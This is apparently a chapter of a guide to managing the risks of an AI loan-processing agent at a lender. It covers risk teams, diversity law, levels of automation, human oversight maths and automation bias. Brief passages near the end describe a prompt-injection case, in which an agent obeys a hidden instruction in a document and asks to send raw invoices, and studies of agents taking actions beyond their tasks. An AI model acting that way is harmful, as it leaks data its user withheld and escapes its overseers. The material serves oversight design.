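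Deborah Mitchell and colleagues found in 1989 that people gave longer and more concrete explanations for events described as certain, and that placing the event in the past or the future made little difference. They did not measure whether the explanations were correct. Klein cited this research in 2007 for the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, but the research doesn't support that claim. A later experiment, in which Klein took part, found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did, which is useful only if they were overconfident.

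### From discussion to decision

The person who knows most about a risk should introduce it to the group. The chair should also tell everyone beforehand who knows what, since groups tend to neglect facts that only one member has. Garold Stasser and colleagues tested this in 1995 by having groups of three students solve a murder mystery. Each student had extra clues about one suspect. Telling students privately about their own extra knowledge did little. When the researchers told the whole group who knew about which suspect, members discussed more of the clues that only one of them had.

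People also keep quiet because they expect trouble. Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees in 2003, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson found that hospital units with more supportive managers reported more medication errors, probably because nurses there were less afraid to report them. So the lender's executives shouldn't treat a growing risk register as a sign that the project is failing. Both studies were small, and neither shows that a particular rule makes people speak up. NIST recommends protecting whistleblowers, which gives staff another way to raise concerns when they can't do so in the meeting.

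Members won't always agree, and the register should record the disagreement. An entry might read: "Loan officer: high, because a third of files are photographs. Engineer: low, because the supplier's update handles photographs." The lender can then see which test would settle the matter, which would be hidden by a compromise rating of "medium".

One named person then decides what to do about each risk and answers every serious objection in writing, including what evidence would change the decision. The evidence that written answers help is indirect. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded from a 1999 review that having to justify a decision makes people think more carefully mainly when they know about the requirement before they commit themselves, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect to be asked how they reached the decision. If the lender asks for reasons only after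 the launch, the person who made the decision will probably just defend it.

NIST says that decisions on whether to proceed should be independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests, so the manager whose bonus depends on proceeding in June should not make the decision.

### Tokens, late consultation and missing authority

In 1977, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter described how the few saleswomen at a large American company became "tokens", whom colleagues treated as representatives of all women. The lender would make the same mistake if it asked the one formerly self-employed member of its team what self-employed people think. That person can say which documents they struggled to produce, but a graphic designer with one regular client has little in common with a roofer. NIST attributes the benefit of a diverse team to how the team behaves, not to "the beliefs or presumed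 beliefs of individual workers".

Inviting two people may also make it easier for each of them to disagree with the group. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity in the 1950s, participants often agreed with a majority that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. A single ally who gave the right answer reduced the majority's influence to about a quarter of what it was without one. Judging lines is much simpler than judging risks, but the result suggests that a second debt adviser would contribute more than just a second list.

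Consultation often comes too late to influence the main decisions. If the lender signs a three-year contract in January and shows the agent to applicants in May, the applicants can comment on the wording of the refusal letter but not on whether to use an agent. NIST advises organisations to involve people from the moment they commission a system, and warns of "participation washing", in which a company gains credit for consulting people without giving them any influence. It recommends telling participants what the consultation is for. The lender could go further by publishing a list of the decisions that are still open and later reporting what it changed.

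Even early advice has little effect if nobody can delay the launch. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board of outside experts. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones anyway. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board had no power to stop the company, and its members got their way, at least for a time, by resigning publicly. A small lender's advisers would not attract public attention by resigning, so they need formal power. For instance, the lender could agree in advance to postpone the launch if the agent is wrong in more than 3% of cases involving self-employed people.

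The work can also be hard on the people who do it. Testing a system for insults against one's own group can cause distress, and panellists who talk about a refused loan may have to relive a difficult time. The lender should pay them at a professional rate, let them skip questions, and avoid asking the same few people every time. Its own staff need protection too. In experiments that Linda Babcock and colleagues published in 2017, women in mixed groups volunteered more often than men for a task that nobody wanted, and others asked them to do it more often. Risk work that doesn't count towards promotion could easily go to women too, so the lender should include it in job descriptions and reduce the other duties of staff who do it.

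### What employment law allows

GOVERN 3.1 recommends a demographically diverse team, but US employers may not create one by choosing members for their race or sex. The main law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employers with at least 15 employees. In March 2025, the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private companies, published guidance on diversity programmes. The EEOC's *What To Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* warns against any employment action "motivated—in whole or in part—by" race, sex or another protected trait. Its examples include quotas, "balancing" a workforce, and choosing whom to interview. A longer set of questions and answers (mostly reprinted in FEDweek, a publication for federal employees) adds job duties and work assignments. A place on the lender's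 risk team would probably count as a work assignment.

An employee can sue without having lost pay. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police officer was transferred with no change in rank or pay, and the Supreme Court required her to show only "some harm". An engineer might meet that standard if the lender left him off a prestigious team because he was a man.

The lender also could not defend selecting people for demographic diversity by proving that mixed teams find more risks. According to the EEOC's answers in FEDweek, Title VII has no "diversity interest" exception, and business necessity cannot excuse intentional discrimination. A narrow exemption covers jobs that genuinely require a person of a particular sex, religion or national origin, but it never covers race or colour.

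CAPLAW's *New EEOC Technical Assistance on DEI in the Workplace* (2025) points out that the 2025 documents have no binding force. But a 1996 federal appeals court decision leads to much the same result. The court ruled against a New Jersey school board that had laid off a White teacher and kept an equally qualified Black colleague to preserve diversity. It held that diversity, as opposed to remedying past discrimination, could not justify the choice under Title VII.

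The EEOC went further in May 2026, when it sued The New York Times, alleging that the company had denied a White man a promotion because of his race or sex. The newspaper called the suit politically motivated, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *US government sues New York Times* (2026). On 29 June the EEOC (2026) voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, saying that they conflicted with Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions. Employers who follow the old guidelines from now on can no longer use good-faith reliance on them as a defense, as DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, explains. In December the agency approved the withdrawal of its guidelines on selection procedures and adverse impact, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Adverse impact arises when a neutral-looking requirement excludes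 one group disproportionately. Title VII still forbids such requirements unless the employer can show that they relate to the job.

*EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (J. J. Keller, 2026) notes that the June vote did not overturn *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), the Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary affirmative action. Both concerned plans to correct a marked imbalance in jobs that had long excluded Black workers or women, so they would be a weak defence for a lender whose aim was to find more software faults.

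Many diversity measures remain lawful. The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2026) distinguishes between expanding opportunity and making decisions based on race or sex, and notes that the EEOC's chair has not said employers must stop recruiting more widely or tracking demographic data. The National Women's Law Center's *Advancing Diversity, Equity, Inclusion, and Accessibility in a Time of Uncertainty* likewise argues that programmes remain legal if they don't base decisions on protected traits. The law also differs by trait. Federal disability law doesn't let people without a disability sue an employer for preferring someone who has one, so the lender has more freedom to recruit a blind tester.

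These limits partly apply to outside panels too. Title VII generally doesn't cover independent contractors, but the Civil Rights Act of 1866 bans racial discrimination in contracts, including those with consultants. Inviting "self-employed applicants" is legally much safer than inviting members of one race.

European Union law leaves somewhat more room for positive action. Its rule on race and ethnic origin lets member states keep or adopt measures to "prevent or compensate for disadvantages" (Better Regulation, *Article 5 Positive action*, 2000). EU law also permits positive action on sex in employment. Waddington and Bell (2011) see a tension between the EU treaty, which presents such action as part of full equality, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which seems to present it as an exception to equal treatment. The EU's Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally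 qualified women in 1995. In 1997 it accepted a preference that left room to consider each man's individual circumstances, and in 2000 it rejected choosing a less qualified candidate.

A European lender must therefore check its national law, and even a lawful preference will usually only break a tie between candidates. These rules exist to offset disadvantage, so they fit a plan to recruit more women engineers better than a plan to diversify a team so that it finds more risks. The AI Act encourages diverse teams but doesn't change these rules.

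### Selecting for knowledge

The lender can avoid most of these problems by selecting for the experience missing from its table. It can ask for someone who has dealt with changed surnames or parental leave in payroll records, rather than advertise for a woman. It can ask for experience of testing websites with a screen reader, rather than ask whether applicants are disabled, which US law mostly forbids before a job offer. Anyone may apply, but advertising through debt charities, small-business associations and disability organisations will reach people whom a software recruiter would miss.

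A short exercise can then test the knowledge directly. Each candidate receives the description of the agent and five invented loan files, and has 40 minutes to list what could go wrong. Two assessors, who don't see the candidates' names, count the plausible risks that are not already in the present team's register. A candidate who finds five risks, four of them new, is a better choice for this team than one who finds twelve, only two of them new.

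Such exercises, which personnel psychologists call work samples, predict job performance moderately well. Paul Sackett and colleagues put the average correlation at 0.33 in a 2022 reanalysis of earlier research. That figure comes from ordinary jobs, and nobody has established how well work samples predict the ability to foresee AI risks. The scoring also depends on what the assessors find plausible. If both are engineers, they may reject the risk about unopened post, so one should come from outside the project.

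## Dividing decisions between people and AI

The lender's risk team has to decide what the agent may do by itself and when a loan officer must step in. It also has to decide which parts of its own work to give to an AI model, since a model can list harms and test the agent too. Organisations are expected to define these roles under GOVERN 3.2, but it gives little help with how to divide the decisions.

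### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers had this problem long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and ranked the ways of sharing the work on a scale of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later gave the scale in roughly this form:

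| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
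| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

An agent that only recommends a refusal works at level 4. If it also sends the refusal letter once the loan officer clicks to approve, it works at level 5. If it sends the letter at five o'clock unless an officer objects, it works at level 6, and a wrong refusal can reach the applicant because the officer was too busy that afternoon to check it.

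A single level is too coarse for a whole system, so Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages and let each have its own level:

| Stage | At the lender | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The agent reads payslips and bank statements and copies out the figures | 7 |
| Analysing it | The agent works out average income and compares it with the repayments | 7 |
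| Choosing | The agent recommends approval, refusal or a request for more documents | 4 |
| Acting | The agent sends the letter | 5 for refusals, 7 for document requests |

This arrangement gives the officer the final say on refusals, but the officer still depends on the agent for the facts. If the agent skips a page at the first stage, the officer will see a tidy summary with the wrong income.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge an arrangement mainly by how it affects people's workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and skills. For example, loan officers who see only difficult files may forget what a normal one looks like. Designers would then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

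More automation doesn't always take control away from people, though the ten-level scale also suggests that it does. An agent that finds every deposit in six months of statements and highlights the line behind each figure does more of the work than one that prints a total, and the officer can correct it more easily.

### In the loop or on the loop

Current guidance mostly uses a simpler split. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each AI output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the bank regulator's guidance, adds that the person monitoring needs the authority and the practical ability to intervene. A person who is allowed to stop the AI but sees only a monthly report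 would lack that practical ability.

The choice depends partly on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. A needless request for another payslip takes an applicant ten minutes, but after a wrong refusal a family may lose the house they wanted, and the lender can't reverse that once the seller has found another buyer. So the lender might let the agent send requests unsupervised but involve an officer in refusals. The lender should also look at what follows each action. If the system closes an application after two weeks without a reply, an applicant who has stopped opening their post will be refused without an officer's involvement.

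Volume limits how many applications a person can really approve. At 30 minutes a file, reading all 20,000 applications in full would take 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six full-time officers. Reading only the 2,000 from self-employed applicants would take 1,000 hours. A single officer assigned to approve everything would have about five minutes per file. The lender could then claim to have a human in the loop even though nobody was reading the bank statements. Some other decisions, such as blocking a stolen card, must be made within seconds, so a person can only be on the loop.

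Someone also has to be accountable for each decision. US law entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons, so the lender needs a person who can give and defend them. European data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to a credit score on which lenders relied heavily. The restriction may therefore still apply when the person who signs off always follows the score. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that a bank should be able to name the one person accountable for each AI agent.

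Relative accuracy also matters. Researchers have studied this criterion most, and their results support human approval less than one might expect.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

US bank regulators have only recently addressed AI agents. In April 2026 they revised their joint guidance on the statistical models that banks use, but left out generative and agentic AI because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they were "novel and rapidly evolving". On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess such systems, including those that banks use for credit decisions.

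Under this framework, a bank may classify the risk of a use by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much power to act the bank gives the AI) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The lender's equivalent might be a ten-line script that closes applications after two weeks without a reply. Few people would call that script AI, but it can do more damage than a highly capable model that only summarises meetings.

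If human oversight, one of the three factors, lowers a system's risk rating, and that rating determines how much oversight the system needs, a bank could get a lower rating by adding a reviewer who approves everything. The bank can avoid this by first rating the consequences as if there were no oversight, then deciding how much to add.

Morrison Foerster lists further factors a bank might weigh, including reversibility, the sensitivity of the data, how well anyone can explain the output, and how many other systems depend on it. Before launch and after any major change, the bank may also record what the agent is and isn't for, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and what should trigger human review or suspension. For example, the lender might record that its agent is not for changing an applicant's stated income, and that a sudden rise in refusals should trigger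 suspension.

The framework isn't binding, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with it. A bank can still use it to predict an examiner's questions. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

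### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested the common assumption that a person and an AI system together will beat either one alone. It used 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, although only 171 of the results came with a measurement of the AI working alone.

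Both meta-analyses express differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the 2026 figures mean that a person with AI beats a person without it about 65% of the time, but beats whichever of the person and the AI is better alone only about 40% of the time. Leaving the task to the better one therefore usually worked better than combining them.

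In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors mostly didn't benefit from access to an AI that was better at diagnosis than they were. Fifty doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access to it.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the effect of combining people and AI depended heavily on which was better alone. Adding AI to a stronger person produced a gain of 0.46 over that person alone, while adding a person to a stronger AI produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Tasks that involved choosing between set options showed a loss of 0.27, and creative tasks showed a gain of 0.19, though the latter figure rests on only 34 results and could be chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made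 the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement the lender plans to use. As models improve, the AI will more often be the stronger partner, and routine human approval will more often reduce accuracy.

Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having them share each decision. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate sub-tasks to the person and the AI in advance, too few to establish anything. Newer evidence is stronger. People and AI working together had better results in experiments with some division of labour, whether compared with the person alone or with the better of the person and the AI. This is a correlation across experiments that also differed in other ways, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

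The 2026 figures also have an unusual weakness, because AI agents carried out the review, from searching 15,495 records to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each step and had a second agent, built on a different family of models, check a larger sample. They acknowledge that different families may make similar errors. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments used models that suppliers have since replaced. Still, two sets of studies with almost no overlap showed the same pattern.

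### What a pair needs to beat its better member

A pair can outperform its better member only if the two make different mistakes and someone can tell whom to trust on a given case. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did two tasks with the help of an AI that was equally accurate at both:

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
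| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |

Suppose that the pair is always right when both would have been right alone, always wrong when both would have been wrong, and picks the right answer in a share s of the cases where only one of them has it. Then

accuracy = both right + s × only one right

If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, both would be right on 0.81 × 0.73 = 59% of the birds, and only one on 36%. To reach 90% accuracy, people would have had to side with the right answer in about 86% of the cases where only one was right. With the hotel reviews, both would be right 40% of the time and only one 48% of the time, so 69% accuracy means people chose correctly in about 60% of the cases where only one was right. Always following the AI would have given the right answer in 69% of those cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at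 a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

Choosing well between a person's answer and the AI's doesn't help when both are wrong. If the AI had failed on every bird that the people misidentified, even a pair that always chose the better answer would have scored 81%, the same as the people alone.

The lender can apply this to its own figures. The agent gets 3% of self-employed applications wrong and 0.5% of the others. Suppose that loan officers working alone get 2% of both wrong:

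| Who decides | Wrong, of 2,000 self-employed | Wrong, of 18,000 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Officers alone | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Officers decide for the self-employed, agent for the rest | 40 | 90 | 130 |

The split gives better results than either the agent or the officers alone, and nobody has to judge whom to trust on a particular file. For the self-employed, having an officer also see the agent's recommendation would improve results further if the officer picks the right answer in more than 60% of the cases where only one of them has it (again assuming independent errors). For everyone else, the officer would need to be right in more than 80% of such cases just to avoid making the agent's results worse. Few lenders know whether their officers are that accurate, but they can measure it on past files.

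### AI-written risk lists

Listing harms is open-ended, so it is more like the creative tasks than like choosing between approval and refusal. An AI model can produce fifty possible harms in a minute, including some that a person might be too embarrassed to mention in front of the chief engineer. But it has no information about this lender's files or office habits unless somebody supplies it.

In 2024, Zijie Wang and colleagues tested Farsight, a tool that uses a language model to suggest who might use a planned AI application, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. In a study of 42 people who build such applications, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. The study measured which harms people thought of, and nobody could check whether those harms were real.

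AI models can also do the testing. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write questions for another and uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies, a number human testers could hardly match. But an automatic classifier decided which replies were offensive, so the method could miss any kind of insult the classifier didn't recognise. At the lender, a model could generate thousands of forged payslips overnight, but a fraud investigator should check whether they resemble real forgeries.

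AI help can also make people's ideas more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. If the same thing happened with risks, AI help would improve each team member's list but narrow the combined list, leaving a team that wants broad coverage worse off.

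The team can prevent this by adding the model's list only after members have written their own. Someone who knows the work then decides which of the model's suggestions could happen at this lender. Reviewing 50 suggested harms at two minutes each takes 100 minutes. Finding even five new and plausible risks would probably be worth that time.

### Whether several AI agents add variety

A lender could go further and ask five AI agents for lists, perhaps from five suppliers. This would help only if the agents overlook different things, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the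 second, compared with 13% and 33% for random choices.

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed on more errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so models' errors may become more alike as models improve. Buying from two suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that the models will make different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

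For estimates, the variance formula shows what such correlations cost. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If each estimate has variance s², then averaging gives:

- three AI models with a correlation of 0.77: s²(0.77 + 0.23/3) = 0.85s²
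- three people with a correlation of 0.2: s²(0.2 + 0.8/3) = 0.47s²

Averaging three models' estimates instead of using one removes about 15% of the variance, while averaging three people's estimates removes more than half. A good model's single estimate may still be more accurate than the average of three people's.

Voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer about 98.7% of the time. Still, a vote on risk lists would remove a harm that only one model mentioned, so the lender should pool the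 lists and have people judge each item.

Many organisations now use one AI model to check another, and here shared errors are most dangerous because agreement looks like confirmation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 models on simple true-or-false claims. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of cases that both get wrong is

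p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The lender's agent makes 60 mistakes on 2,000 self-employed files. If a second model with the same 3% error rate checked its work, the number of mistakes that both would make depends on ρ:

- 2 mistakes if their errors were independent
- 17 with a correlation of 0.26
- 23 with a correlation of 0.36

The last two correlations are the averages Gorbett and colleagues found for models from different families and from the same family when they read each model's verdict from its internal activity. In their tests, choosing a partner from another family made little difference to the share of false claims that both models accepted, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the verdicts and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as their similarity. The same is true in the lender's case, where a checker from the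 same family with an error rate of 1% would share only 13 of the agent's mistakes, fewer than the less accurate outsider would.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. The lender could ask both models whether an applicant's average monthly income is above $3,000, and separately whether it is $3,000 or less. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, because one of those answers must be wrong. This check misses cases where both models give the same wrong answer consistently across the two questions.

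Adding more AI judges soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), whom Gorbett and colleagues cite, found that a panel of nine leading models carried about as much independent information as two votes. A group of AI agents therefore seems to add much less variety than the same number of people with different experience. None of these studies had people and models list the risks of one system, so the size of the gap for that task is unknown. The lender can probably get more variety by giving its agents different evidence than by buying different brands. One agent could read last year's complaints, another the supplier's technical documents, and a third the debt adviser's notes.

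When lenders use similar models, they also create a risk that no single lender will notice. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each chose an AI model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. If lenders' agents behave similarly, the other lenders may also refuse a builder whom one lender wrongly refuses, so this risk should be in the risk register.

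### Who does what at the lender

The lender can now fill in a table of roles. It covers both the risk team's work and the daily handling of applications:

| Step | What the AI does | Who approves | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| List possible harms | Adds its list after people have written theirs | Risk team | Chief risk officer |
| Estimate how often each will happen | Runs past applications and counts errors for each group | Risk team, after checking a sample by hand | Chief risk officer |
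| Test the agent before launch | Writes forged documents, hidden instructions and ordinary applications | Security specialist and former loan officer | Head of security |
| Accept the remaining risks and launch | Nothing | Chief risk officer, whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch | Chief executive |
| Read documents and calculate income | All of it, with a link to the source of each figure | Nobody in advance; overseer checks samples | Head of lending |
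| Ask for a missing document | Sends the request | Nobody in advance; overseer monitors | Operations manager |
| Close an application after no reply | Flags it | Loan officer, after a phone call | Operations manager |
| Approve an ordinary application below a set amount | Approves it | Nobody in advance; overseer monitors | Head of lending |
| Decide on a self-employed application | Recommends | Loan officer, who reads the file in full | Head of lending |
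| Refuse any application | Drafts the refusal and the reasons | Loan officer | Head of lending |
| Reconsider a refusal that an applicant challenges | Nothing | A second loan officer | Head of complaints |

The last column names one accountable person in each row, who need not be the person who approves the decision. A loan officer who has five minutes to review a refusal shouldn't take the blame for a target that the head of lending set.

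Under the row on refusals, the lender gives up some accuracy. The agent makes fewer mistakes than the officers on ordinary applications, so their review may turn some correct refusals into loans that borrowers can't repay. The lender accepts this because a refusal is hard to reverse and somebody has to be able to explain it. It can limit the damage by requiring an officer who overrides the agent to note which fact in the file the agent missed or misread.

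The lender will have to revise the table when the figures it is based on change. If an update cuts the agent's errors on self-employed applications from 3% to 1%, officers deciding alone would make twice as many mistakes as the agent. The lender would then need a reason other than accuracy for leaving those decisions to officers.

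## Making human oversight work

Under the lender's table of roles, a loan officer reviews every refusal before it is issued, and an overseer reviews the decisions that the agent makes alone after they are made. Both can override the agent by replacing its recommendation with their own decision. Overrides correct some mistakes and introduce others, so a person who checks an AI can make the results worse.

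### When checking adds errors

Suppose the lender has expanded, and its agent now makes 400 recommendations a day, of which 2% are wrong. Without an overseer, that means 8 errors a day. An overseer who reads all 400 catches half of the errors, but also overrides 3% of the 392 correct recommendations:

- errors missed: 8 × 0.5 = 4
- errors added: 392 × 0.03 = about 12
- total: about 16

The overseer has doubled the number of errors by overriding only 3 in 100 correct recommendations, because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1. If the overseer overrides only 0.5% of the correct ones, the added errors fall to about 2 and the total to about 6.

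To find the dividing line, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that the overseer overrides. For each recommendation, the overseer removes e × c errors on average and adds (1 − e) × f. Checking therefore reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If the AI has an error rate of 2% and the overseer catches half of the errors, f, the share of correct recommendations that the overseer overrides, has to stay below 0.01 ÷ 0.98, or about 1%. The limit becomes stricter as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the same overseer can override only about one correct recommendation in 400 before oversight causes more errors than it prevents.

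The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed error does w times as much harm as a wrong override, the left side becomes w × e × c, and the overseer with the 3% rate is worth having once w exceeds about 3. If the lender decides that a wrongful refusal is more than three times as bad as an unpaid loan, it should have officers check refusals, where a missed error is a wrongful refusal and a wrong override is at worst a bad loan. The same reasoning counts against checking approvals, where the harms are reversed.

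### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the share of errors that people catch. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a loan officer refuses a builder whose bank statements show ample income. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as a forged payslip that the agent accepted.

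Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
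|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong on more than half of the misleading cases. Bad advice may not explain the whole drop, since correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and accuracy fell below it when the advice was wrong.

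Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a statistical test could barely distinguish doctors' notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but the result doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

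Newer experiments use agents that hand over finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The lender would therefore learn little by asking its officers how sure they are.

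Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed. If the same holds for lending, the lender should choose overseers who know loan files well rather than those who use the agent most.

Visible failures made the programmers more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task where the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Their overall success rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they saw their first-round results. Practice could explain some of this improvement, and the samples are small, but telling officers how their earlier decisions turned out is easy enough to try.

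### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask a person for permission before they send a message, delete a file or spend money. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well this works with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions without being asked.

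People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. In a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to people, including all seven unauthorised ones. People still approved 46% of the unauthorised ones. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions that came up. Some approvals were reasonable, though. One "unauthorised" action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would probably welcome.

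An action can also look harmless when the harm lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then follows a hidden instruction in a document, copies the raw invoices into a file, and asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

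Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a plain prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log lowered it to 33%. A fourth display linked the same facts into a statement of what the action would do, and people who saw it approved 24%. The last improvement could be due to chance, but the advantage of the fuller displays over the plain prompt is large. However, the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%.

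These figures can go into the condition for useful checking:

| Arrangement | Errors caught (c) | Correct actions rejected (f) | AI error rate above which checking helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 15.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked history | 75.8% | 14.2% | 15.7% |

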